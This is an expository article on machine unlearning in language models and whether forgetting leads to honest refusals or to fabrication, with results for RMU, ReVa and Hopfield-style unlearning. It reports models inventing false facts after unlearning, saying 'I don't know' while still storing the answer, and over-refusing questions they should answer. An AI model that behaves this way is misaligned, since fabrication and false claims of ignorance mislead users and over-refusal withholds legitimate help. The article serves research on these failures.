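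$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{average of } \lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2$$

over the tokens of the forget set. Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets its strength. Whatever the forgotten text was about, the later layers receive much the same noise. They can still turn it into fluent sentences, and the loss doesn't depend on what those sentences claim. A related method, ME+GD, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. This rewards being uncertain but not saying so.

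Refusal training raises the probability of a reply such as "I don't know". It rewards only the words of the reply, so it does not penalize the model for retaining the fact.

Substitution trains the model to give a different answer. Eldan and Russinovich wanted Llama-2-7B to predict what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would predict. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions. They first trained a copy further on the books and marked down every token that became more likely:

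$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

Each $v$ is a list of scores for the possible next tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. They also had GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the books, with generic replacements such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They replaced about 1,500 of these in the text and recorded the original model's predictions on the altered text. Then they trained the model to make these generic predictions when it read the real text.

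After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to nearly zero. A generic continuation does no harm in a story, but when asked who Harry Potter is, the model called him "a British actor, writer, and director". It also said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. The training objective rewards such answers because it favors text that a model not trained on the books would plausibly produce.

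### Would perfect removal make a model honest?

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving the term "machine unlearning" for methods that leave a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Eldan and Russinovich were also aiming for such a model. An invented answer isn't necessarily a failure by this standard, because a retrained model has never read about the subject, and Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that a model like that will often make up facts that follow no pattern.

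A model that refuses every question can also fail this standard. Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model may still give partly right or reasonable answers. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance therefore has to train it to do so separately, even if the removal is perfect.

### Counting refusals and inventions

Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, were early to worry about what replaces a forgotten answer. In their example, a model that has unlearned John Smith's address gives a different address, which could cause new harm. They picked sets of five answers from a general knowledge quiz, such as Rudyard Kipling, and trained LLaMA-7B to say "I don't know" to questions with those answers. Ordinary questions with their usual answers made up 85% of the training data. They then sorted the replies to new questions into three groups,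 which few later studies do:

| Questions | Right | "I don't know" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forget, before training | 74.0% | 0% | 26.0% |
| To forget, after training | 7.0% | 74.3% | 18.7% |
| To keep, before training | 49.9% | 0% | 50.1% |
| To keep, after training | 49.8% | 10.2% | 40.0% |

The model also answered "I don't know" to a tenth of the questions it was supposed to keep answering. These extra refusals seem to have replaced mainly wrong answers, because the share of right answers barely changed while the share of other answers, most of them presumably wrong, fell by ten percentage points. Some right answers could also have become refusals without changing the totals much. A second model, GPT-J, showed the same pattern.

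Tests must also include questions the model should still answer, because it may say "I don't know" to those too. When the researchers used ROME, a method for editing single facts, to insert "I don't know" as an answer, LLaMA gave that reply to 82% of the questions it was meant to forget and 83% of the questions it was meant to keep answering.

### Asking a second time

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearned models decline to answer and keep declining. The researchers compared nine methods based on gradient ascent, scrambling or refusal training. They left out substitution because they thought a made-up substitute misleads users more than open uncertainty does, and because substitution doesn't adapt well to broad subjects.

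The researchers tested the unlearning of hazardous biology knowledge, which developers may want to remove to prevent misuse. They put about 1,200 questions to each model, with and without a reminder to decline if unsure. Whenever a model declined, they asked whether it was really sure it didn't know. They counted a refusal as stable if the model answered yes or declined again.

| Model | Declined | Declined and held to it |
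|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| BLUR (a variant of RMU) | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU removed the targeted knowledge effectively and did little damage to other abilities, but the model declined to answer no more often than before. Its refusal rate of 1.4% is practically zero, because the software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 2% of ordinary answers. In one example, the researchers asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. The RMU model wrote a made-up description of it, while the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens.

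With refusal training on top of RMU, the refusal rate was 63% at first but fell to 26% at the follow-up, so the refusals were unstable. Because the follow-up only asked for yes or no, the drop doesn't measure how often the model would have gone on to invent an answer.

Four of the five gradient-ascent methods wrecked the model. They cut right answers on a general knowledge test from 1,591 to 53, and the models stopped following instructions altogether. Gu and colleagues blame objectives that have no limit. Their explanation is right for plain gradient ascent but not for NPO, whose loss levels off, though a low $\beta$ could delay this long enough to do similar damage.

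Their own method, ReVa, starts from a model that has already been through RMU. They asked this model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular man has in his brain, and told it to admit when it didn't know. They averaged its internal signals just before each reply to get a direction $r$ associated with admitting ignorance. They then trained the model on the forget set again with RMU's loss, replacing the random direction $u$ with $r$. This took about 6 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for ordinary refusal training.

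ReVa gives the model a signal to decline, whether or not the model has its own signals about what it knows. It worked only after RMU's scrambling. Without RMU, the model declined just 2% of the questions and still got 65% of the multiple-choice questions right, the same as before. With both steps, it got 31% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

In a longer test, ReVa's refusal rate also fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds of reworded questions. All the results come from one set of questions on one subject, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for private data or ordinary facts.

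### A false "I don't know"

Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. Some models chose it very often after gradient ascent, which looked like honesty. After NPO, a model with 8 billion weights chose it 71% of the time.

The researchers then changed the text of the fifth option to "I like the weather in California". The model still chose it 71% of the time. It had learned to avoid the first four options, and the words in the fifth made no difference.

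They next shuffled the options in their main model, which has 7 billion weights, so that a preference for one position would no longer matter:

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Refusal training | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |

Choosing at random among five options would select each one 20% of the time. The original model chose "I don't know" least often, but it was the best at distinguishing that answer from an irrelevant remark about the weather. "I don't know" was a more appropriate answer for the unlearned models, but they chose it only slightly more often than the weather remark.

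ReVa didn't solve this problem either. In the ordinary version of the test, where "I don't know" is the last option, models trained with ReVa chose it at most about 9% of the time. A model can evidently learn to decline open questions without learning to choose "I don't know" from a list.

### Hidden and removed knowledge

A model may also say "I don't know" about something it still has stored. After refusal training, the 8-billion-weight model declined to answer 15% of open-ended questions, up from 6%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same subject fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%.

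*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the information in the model. The paper distinguishes it from parametric unlearning, which tries to remove information by changing the weights. Neither a refusal nor a change in the weights proves that the information is gone. Yoon and colleagues note that much supposedly unlearned knowledge has proved recoverable.

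How much it matters whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden depends on the purpose of the unlearning. If a model declines to give a chemist's birthday, the person asking doesn't get a false date in either case. The chemist, who wanted the date deleted, has more reason to care whether it is still stored. The reply "I don't know" is also misleading if the model still stores the answer and could have given it.

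### Training for honest ignorance

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, set out to get both removal and an honest reply. They call the goal "honest ignorance" and give three conditions:

- The model no longer favours the right answer, and doesn't consistently rank it last either, since that would also set it apart.
- It declines questions about the forgotten material instead of inventing answers.
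- It goes on answering everything else.

They used models that handle both images and text, and first taught the models about invented people with faces and biographies. One part of their method lowers the probability of only the words that state a fact, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". This avoids the damage to ordinary language that Eldan and Russinovich warned about.

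To teach the model to decline, the researchers used a frozen copy of it as a teacher and told the copy that the information was unavailable. The model writes its own replies, and training moves its predictions towards the copy's at each step. Because the copy still has the answer stored and tends to complete it if the model has written the first part, they removed the answer's tokens from the copy's predictions before using them. A further loss on the retain set keeps the model answering other questions.

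They then left out one part at a time. In the forced-choice test, the model had to pick one of four answers and couldn't decline. Another AI model scored the refusals out of 5.

| Version | Right when forced to choose | Score for refusals | Wrongly declined retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.8% | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| No direct suppression of the answer | 50.0% | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| No training to decline | 58.3% | 1.1 | 0% |
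| No training on the retain set | 8.3% | 5.0 | 100% |

Without direct suppression, the model declined well but still picked the right answer half the time, so its refusals hid knowledge it had kept. Chen and colleagues read the version without training to decline as evidence that removing knowledge doesn't teach a model how to respond afterwards. That may be true, but this version had lost very little knowledge, since its 58% is close to the original model's 62% on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Neither part removed knowledge well alone, but the two seem to do so together.

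With the full method, the right answer came first in 16% of cases, second in 30%, third in 30% and last in 24%, which is fairly close to an even spread. The model forgot less completely outside the questions used for training. It still got 40% right on a separate test set, down from 61%.

In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from making things up by changing the model's attention. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), which applies unlearning to false content, describes the dilemma they faced: aggressive unlearning damages the model, while cautious unlearning leaves it making up new content to fill the gap.

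Tan and colleagues mask each token in turn to see how much the model's uncertainty changes, which shows which tokens matter most for the answer. They then train a small set of added weights to shift attention away from those tokens:

$$\hat{a}_j = \frac{a_j\,(1 - s\,m_j)}{\sum_k a_k\,(1 - s\,m_k)}$$

Here $a_j$ is the original attention to token $j$, $m_j$ is 1 for important tokens and 0 for others, and $s$ is the strength of the suppression. If one important token has 60% of the attention, setting $s$ to 0.9 reduces its share to 13%.

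The researchers tested the method on invented authors, one of whom, Evelyn Desmet, was born in Brussels. When asked where she was born, a model using a rival method answered "London, England" and one using theirs answered "Nobody knows." GPT-4, which judged the replies, found no hallucinations on the original questions and a rate of 5–7% when the researchers reworded or distorted them.

"Nobody knows" is a better answer than a false birthplace, but it isn't quite an admission of ignorance, because it means that no one else knows either. That would be false for a real author whose birthplace is on record. An honest model would say only that it doesn't know.

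The same experiment shows that honesty can conflict with the retraining standard. The method that answered "London" scored 0.89 on a measure of how closely each model resembled one retrained without the forgotten authors, while Tan and colleagues' method scored 0.17. They argue that the measure is unsuitable where hallucinations matter, because a refusal or even silence may be preferable to what a retrained model would say. They also acknowledge that their method suppresses behaviour and may leave traces of the knowledge in the model.

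*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) presents a method for models that fill in a whole reply gradually instead of writing it from left to right. After unlearning, the model typically returns an empty reply to questions about the forgotten material and still answers other questions. Models trained with several competing methods invented book titles and authors instead. An empty reply contains no false statement, but a user could easily mistake it for a technical fault.

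### Forgetting what the model never knew

All these methods need a forget set, and whoever writes it may not know what the model has stored. Someone who asks a company to delete personal details can list them but can't see which ones the model learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that trying to remove facts the model never learned can damage what it does know.

They chose 20 invented authors and divided the facts about each into three groups of five. The model had learned two of the groups, but the deletion request covered only one of them. The other group contained facts that the model had never seen. The researchers then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once on the known facts in the request and once with the never-learned facts added. The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the right answers, which was over 99% for all these groups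 at the start:

| Facts | After unlearning known facts only | After adding never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known, in the request | 31% | 29% |
| Known, same authors, not in the request | 62% | 38% |
| Known, other authors | 66% | 41% |

Adding the never-learned facts hardly helped the model forget the requested ones, but it did much more damage to everything else. To explain this, Kim and colleagues estimate how one unlearning step changes the loss on the facts to keep:

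$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\, \langle g_{\text{forget}},\, g_{\text{retain}} \rangle$$

The change depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and on the overlap between the gradients for the two sets. The overlap was small for a known fact, which suggests that the step mostly affected what the model had stored about that author. It was much larger for a fact the model had never learned. In that case the model has no stored answer to remove, so the step presumably lowers the answer's probability by damaging general abilities that the model also uses for other answers.

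The researchers didn't try adding the same number of known facts instead, so part of the extra damage could come from having a larger forget set. They also used gradient ascent here, the most destructive of the common methods, and measured probabilities without checking whether the model invented more answers.

A comparison of larger forget sets supports the same conclusion. Without access to the original training data, the researchers built three sets in which 91%, 68% and 54% of the material was new to the model. A step of unlearning on each set raised the loss on retained facts by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively, though the sets also differed in other ways.

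The set with the lowest share came from their own method, which prompts the model about a person and keeps only the claims it repeats consistently. The method also keeps consistent errors, since the model would give users those too. Even so, more than half of this forget set was material the model had never learned.

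## Can false memories be removed while true ones are kept?

The methods in the last section remove a whole subject, including everything true the model has stored about it. A developer who wants more reliable answers would rather remove only the errors. In 1983, researchers did roughly this in a much simpler kind of network, without having to specify which memories were false.

### Memories that nobody stored

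Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that stores patterns and recalls a whole pattern from a part of it. A pattern is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each neuron. The network stores all its patterns in the weights between pairs of neurons:

$$T_{ij} = \sum_s \mu_i^s\, \mu_j^s \qquad (i \neq j)$$

Here $\mu_i^s$ is the value of neuron $i$ in pattern $s$. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two neurons if they have the same value in it, and subtracts 1 if they differ.

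To recall a pattern, a user sets the neurons to a damaged or incomplete version of it. The neurons then update one at a time, in random order. Each sums its input from the others, $\sum_j T_{ij}\mu_j$, and switches to +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. The network is stable when no neuron changes any more, and its state should then be the stored pattern.

Sometimes it is a state that nobody stored. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, give an example with 16 neurons. They compare it to learning about a white Walter, a black Walter and a grey Harold, where grey is equally similar to black and white:

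| Pattern | Name (neurons 1–8) | Colour (neurons 9–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Walter, white | + + + + − − − − | + + − + − + − − |
| Walter, black | + + + + − − − − | − − + − + − + + |
| Harold, grey | + + − − + + − − | + − − + + − − + |
| Walter, grey (never stored) | + + + + − − − − | + − − + + − − + |

The false memory, "Walter, grey", takes the majority value of the three stored patterns at each neuron. "Walter" has a two-to-one majority wherever the names differ, while white and black cancel out and leave grey. In each stored pattern, every neuron receives an input of 13 in favour of its current value. In "Walter, grey", the weakest such input is only 5, but that is enough to keep the state stable. By the same calculation, "Harold, white" and "Harold, black" are also stable. This small network has three true memories and four mixtures, plus a mirror image of each with all the signs reversed.

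### Unlearning whatever comes up

Hopfield and colleagues' remedy is to start the network from a random state, let it settle, and slightly weaken the state $\mu^f$ that it reaches:

$$\Delta T_{ij} = -\varepsilon\, \mu_i^f\, \mu_j^f$$

The procedure was repeated many times with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01. It doesn't check whether each state is a true memory or a mixture, so it weakens both.

It works because mixtures are usually less stable to begin with. In the 16-neuron example, each round reduces the inputs that support the state it reached by 0.15. It would take 34 rounds to make "Walter, grey" unstable, but 87 to do the same to a stored pattern. In practice, the rounds are spread over many states, and unlearning one state also affects the others. If they fell equally on all seven, the four mixtures would become unstable after about 206 rounds. The inputs that support the true memories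 would by then have dropped from 13 to about 5.6. If every later round landed on a true memory, all three would be lost after another 130 or so. (These figures are calculated from the two formulas.)

The false states therefore don't have to come up more often than the true ones, though it helps if they do. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* says that random starts are more likely to lead to mixtures and other false states than to true memories. In Hopfield and colleagues' simulation of 32 neurons and five memories, however, fewer than half of the starts ended in false states, and unlearning reduced that share. Unlearning also made the true memories more equal in how easily they were reached, because memories that come up more often are weakened more often. The easiest memory to reach came up three times as often as the hardest before unlearning, and only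 1.4 times as often afterward. The researchers warn that too much unlearning destroys the stored memories.

In the same issue of *Nature*, Crick and Mitchison (1983) proposed in *The function of dream sleep* that the brain does something similar. In their theory, REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, activates the brain at random and weakens whatever unwanted patterns appear. "We dream in order to forget," they wrote. They expected an overloaded network to produce bizarre associations, to return to the same few states whatever the input, or to respond to inputs that should evoke nothing. They called the last of these "hallucination", a different meaning from the one used for language models. They also repeated the simulations and confirmed the general result. This shows that the mechanism could work, but it isn't evidence that brains use it.

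### How much unlearning is enough

Later work measured the benefit more precisely. An ordinary Hopfield network can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron before recall breaks down. *Eigenvector dreaming* (Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues, 2023) reports that unlearning raises this limit to about 0.59, so a network of 1,000 neurons could store about 590 random patterns instead of 140. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) reports a limit of about 1, the maximum for networks of this type, when the procedure also strengthens the true memories.

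Benedetti and colleagues also tracked the least stable neuron in any stored pattern. Below the limit of 0.59, unlearning first made every pattern stable, then made the patterns more stable, and finally made some of them unstable again. The network repaired damaged patterns best when every stored pattern had just become stable, so it is better to stop unlearning early.

The right amount of unlearning is easy to miss. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, studied a version of unlearning that subtracts an estimate of the unwanted correlations in one step instead of sampling states. At one setting, they calculated a storage limit of about 0.27 patterns per neuron, but recall was highly sensitive to the strength of the unlearning.

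Mixtures can also be useful. In *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming*, Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network on noisy examples of several hidden classes. With enough examples of a class, their separate stable states merged into one, which let the network recognise new examples. That merged state is a kind of mixture, similar to a majority vote among the noisy examples, which tends to cancel out the noise. Some unlearning helped by separating the classes, but more unlearning also separated examples of the same class, and the network began to overfit.

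They also proved that the amount of unlearning in their model equals one divided by the strength of a penalty on large weights. More unlearning therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty, even though penalties such as weight decay usually make networks forget.

### Why the blind method fails in a language model

The closest equivalent for a language model would be to let it answer questions and train it slightly against whatever it says. On average, this does nothing. Suppose a model gives a chemist's birthday as 3 July with a probability of 90% and 15 June with a probability of 10%. With a learning rate of $\eta$, a step against 3 July lowers that date's score by $0.1\eta$, while a step against 15 June raises it by $0.9\eta$. The model says 3 July nine times as often, so the effects cancel. The same is true of any model that draws its answers $y$ from its own probabilities:

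$$\sum_y p(y)\, \nabla \ln p(y) = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the model instead always gave its most likely answer, training against that answer would weaken confident answers, true or false.

False memories in language models aren't necessarily weaker than true ones. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted absurd claims into the fine-tuning data of a model with 8 billion weights, such as that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. The model still remembered key words from these claims 10,000 steps after it had last seen them. It forgot sensible passages with the same key words much faster. The false claims also affected its other outputs. For example, it began to use the number 79 for how fast mammals run.

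Every 500 steps, Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15% of the changes to the weights and undid the rest. The model could then hardly complete these false claims, though it did about as well on its fine-tuning task as before. But this method selects changes by size, not by whether they encode something true. The researchers didn't test whether a true fact that appeared equally rarely would survive, and there is no obvious reason it would.

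### Training that rewards a model's own false statements

Language models can also pick up false memories from text they wrote. Many developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and reward them if the final answer is right. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take it back, and still correctly name Everest as the highest mountain. The reward then makes everything it wrote more likely, including the sentence about Arizona. In a sense, this is the reverse of Hopfield's procedure, because training strengthens the false state the model reaches instead of weakening it.

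Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether such statements stick. They trained six open models on questions about a set of stories and on general knowledge questions. From reasoning that had led to a right answer, they extracted a false statement and turned it into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options. They then compared how often the model chose it before and after the reward:

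$$m(h) = \text{average recall of } h \text{ after the reward} - \text{recall of } h \text{ just before it}$$

As a control, they did the same with false statements the models had made about questions that were not part of the training. In a separate test, they replaced one of the other options with "None of the above". The table shows averages over the six models:

| | Stories | General knowledge |
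|---|---|---|
| Change in recall, rewarded false statements | +5.7 points | +4.0 points |
| Change in recall, control statements | +0.5 points | −0.1 points |
| Chose "None of the above" before the reward | 27.0% | 32.1% |
| Chose "None of the above" after the reward | 18.8% | 25.8% |

Retracting a statement made almost no difference to recall. On the general knowledge questions, recall rose by about 3.8 points for statements the model had retracted and 3.9 points for the others. The increase lasted through a second pass over the training data. A penalty of commonly used strength for moving away from the starting model reduced the increase by only about half a point.

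Memorisation was strongest for hard questions. The training method compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question, so a rare success gets a larger boost. By the method's usual formula, a right attempt gets about seven times as large a boost when it is the only one right out of eight as when seven of the eight are right. A rare success may also owe more to luck, but any false statements in it still get the full boost.

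An increase of 4 or 5 points is modest, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But the models also gave the rewarded statements a higher probability outside the multiple-choice test. They had many false statements to learn from, since the AI model that checked the sampled reasoning found a false claim in 27–55% of the sentences. "None of the above" is also an imperfect measure of abstention, because it means that the other options are wrong, not "I don't know".

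Accuracy on new questions still rose during training, by about 9 points for the stories and 3 for general knowledge, so an ordinary test would show only improvement. The false statements may have displaced true ones, though the evidence is slight. In a sample of 200 general knowledge questions, 39 happened to include the true answer among the options. On those 39, the number of times models chose the true answer fell from 27 to 15, while choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14.

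A developer could penalise false sentences in the reasoning, but would first have to find them. Atmakuru and Goyal had an AI model compare each claim with the original story or search the web, which cost about $10 to $35 per set of questions. Checking every sentence in a large training run would cost far more. It is also unclear whether to penalise a false statement that the model being trained takes back, since this might discourage it from exploring ideas and correcting itself.

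### Using hallucinations to choose what to unlearn

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, start from the false statements of a finished model. They select 512 questions on which the model is uncertain or the available evidence is thin, and have the model answer them. Each token of an answer then gets a score:

$$h_t = \sigma\big(a\,(1 - \text{support}_t) + b\,(1 - \text{agreement}_t) - c\big)$$

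Support is a checking model's estimate of how well trusted documents back up the words around the token. Agreement is the average probability that the model assigns to the token over eight runs with random parts of the network switched off. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed settings.

The method treats tokens that score at least 0.6 as hallucinated and traces them to the 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer that contributed most. It then learns how far to turn down each of these neurons, without changing the model's weights. A penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to the original ones.

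This cut the share of unsupported generated text, as judged by a second, independent checker, from 27.1% to 11.8%. When a fifth of the evidence was contradictory or out of date, the share was 14.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.6% to 57.7%.

Most of the other tests measured how well the method removes chosen subjects, which can consist entirely of true facts. They also give a better idea of the side effects:

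| Subject to remove | Accuracy on it | Accuracy on material to keep | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 14.6% | 34.6% → 37.2% | 58.6% → 58.9% |
| Law | 56.7% → 15.3% | 71.3% → 48.9% | 58.6% → 56.8% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 14.2% | 45.6% → 52.7% | 58.6% → 57.2% |

Removing law lowered the model's score by 22 points on material it was supposed to keep, but by less than 2 points on MMLU. A small drop in a broad test therefore doesn't show that a model has kept its true facts. Scores on the removed subjects were about 15%, below the 25% that guessing among four options would give. The edited model seems to avoid the right answers, so it must still have some information about which ones they are. In a separate test, attacks designed to extract the removed material recovered 38% of it.

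Zhang and colleagues didn't count how many true facts the model lost when they used the method against hallucinations. Rare facts are probably most at risk. A model's answers about them tend to be uncertain, which lowers the agreement score, and trusted documents are less likely to mention them, which lowers the support score. A true but obscure birthday can score much like an invented one.

The effect of a checker's mistakes depends on the ratio of true to false statements in the model. Suppose a model stores 900 true statements and 100 false ones, and a checker flags 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Removing everything it flags deletes 90 false statements and 90 true ones. Of the 820 that remain, almost 99% are true, up from 90%, but the model has lost a tenth of its true statements.

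In a Hopfield network, a false memory is a state that nobody stored. That definition doesn't work for a language model, which can learn a falsehood from its training text or correctly infer something the text never stated. A developer needs outside evidence to tell true memories from false ones, and with good enough evidence could often teach the model the right answer instead of removing the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues accept that missing knowledge may call for correction.

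In one test, the edited model also refused to answer only 19% of questions about the removed material, compared with 38% for a version of NPO. Zhang and colleagues count the lower rate as an advantage, but they don't report how many of the other replies were new fabrications.

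## What must a model have stored to say "I don't know"?

Deleting a false memory helps users only if the model then declines to answer instead of inventing something else. A model could decline every question without knowing anything, but a useful one has to give Einstein's birthday and decline to give an obscure chemist's. To do this, it needs stored information about which subjects it knows, and forgetting can damage that information as well as the facts.

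### Signals that mark a name as familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such information inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the rest.

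They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal signals as a sum of a few simpler parts:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

Here $x$ is the signal at one position in the text, $b$ is a constant, and each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, usually called a feature. The strength $a_j$ is zero for most features at any moment. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did.

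A few features, mostly in the middle layers, separated known names from unknown ones well for all four kinds of name. A "known" feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and an "unknown" feature was active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" feature was active more often and the "known" feature less often.

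To find out whether these features affect what a model does, the researchers added a multiple of one to the model's signals at the name:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d$$

The researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smallest model, which declined some of them. When they boosted the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Refusals dropped sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" signal.

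The added signals were about twice as strong as the model's own, and the effects were weaker in two larger models. Still, the features clearly influence whether a model declines to answer. The researchers found them in the base model, which has not been trained as a chatbot. Chat training therefore seems to have used a familiarity signal that the model already had, and damage to the base model's memory could affect refusals too.

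The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Boosting it reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that extract facts about that name. If forgetting made a name less familiar, the model might therefore have more trouble retrieving facts it still stored.

### Declining by default

A model could decline when it detects an unfamiliar subject, or it could decline by default and answer only when it detects a familiar one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the second arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it lacks information are active by default. When a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known subjects become active and suppress the default ones, so the model answers.

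When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer because it didn't recognise the name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, it answered chess. Given the start of a sentence to complete outside the chat format, it guessed pickleball without any intervention. Declining by default therefore seems to come from training the model as an assistant, while the tendency to guess comes from the original training on text.

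On this account, a model declines questions about people by default and needs information about a person to stop declining. If it forgets someone completely, including the name, it should return to that default and give an honest "I don't know".

This account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. A model also declines by default only if its developers trained it to. That may be one reason scrambling a model's knowledge of biology in the unlearning experiments didn't make it decline more often.

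### A familiar name with a missing fact

If familiarity with a name switches off the default, a model should invent answers when it recognises the name but lacks the fact. Anthropic reports that this happens. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. It had recognised his name, and some of the "known" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any suppression, to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

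Partial forgetting could produce the same state. Many texts mention a fairly well-known chemist, and each can renew the model's familiarity with the name, but only a few give the date of birth. If weight decay erodes whatever the text rarely renews, as Gao and colleagues calculated, the model could still recognise the chemist after losing the date. The risk is probably lower for people whose names are also rare, because the model loses both the name and the date.

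Nobody seems to have tested this. Kaplan and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave wrong countries for real cities they used to place correctly, as the account predicts for familiar names. But the researchers didn't measure familiarity or give the models a way to abstain. A direct test would record the familiarity features for a set of names, remove facts by pruning or fine-tuning, and check whether the features remain and whether the model then invents answers.

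The closest evidence comes from models of different sizes. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) concluded that a family of Polish language models can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. However, the number of familiar athletes about whom the models answered reliably rose from 0 to 19 out of 42 as the models got larger. The study tried to track this reliability using measures of internal activity, but none worked. The smaller models recognised the athletes without knowing the facts about them. Partial forgetting would leave a model in the same state, but these models had never learned the facts well enough.

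Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists, with a right and a wrong candidate for each. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if fame alone caused the errors. One Claude model erred in 17.4% of those cases and 34.2% of the others. The study attributes the errors to associations between a person and a particular institution, award or field. This doesn't refute the familiarity account, because models also store more facts about famous people. The account predicts that a model will invent the most about moderately famous people, whom it recognises but has stored few facts about.

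Whether a model admits ignorance also depends on the kind of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four chat models about made-up subjects, such as which constellation a star called Bolo-03459 belongs to. The right response was always to decline. For some relations between subject and answer, a single simple formula converts a model's internal signal for the subject into its signal for the answer, and it produces an answer for any name, real or invented. The better such a formula fitted a relation, the more often the models invented answers, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

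### Knowing which facts are there

A model that recognises a name still needs to judge whether it has the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that helps with this by examining a small chat model's internal signals just before it gave right or wrong answers. The feature distinguished the wrong answer from the right one in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, which makes it a useful but far from reliable warning. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on statements such as that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

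Such signals may depend on the facts themselves. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. An answer recalled from a false memory would then look as sound as one recalled from a true memory. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models detected more false sentences where they could supply more of the right answers themselves. A model that loses facts about a subject may therefore also get worse at detecting its own errors about it.

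Models can also learn how much they have stored about someone. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) trained models on diary entries by different people, then asked them to list every entry by one person. A model that hadn't learned how many there were would stop early or make up extra ones. All the models tested could do the task if they were large enough. The study didn't test whether a model that had forgotten two of a person's five entries would list only three or invent two more.

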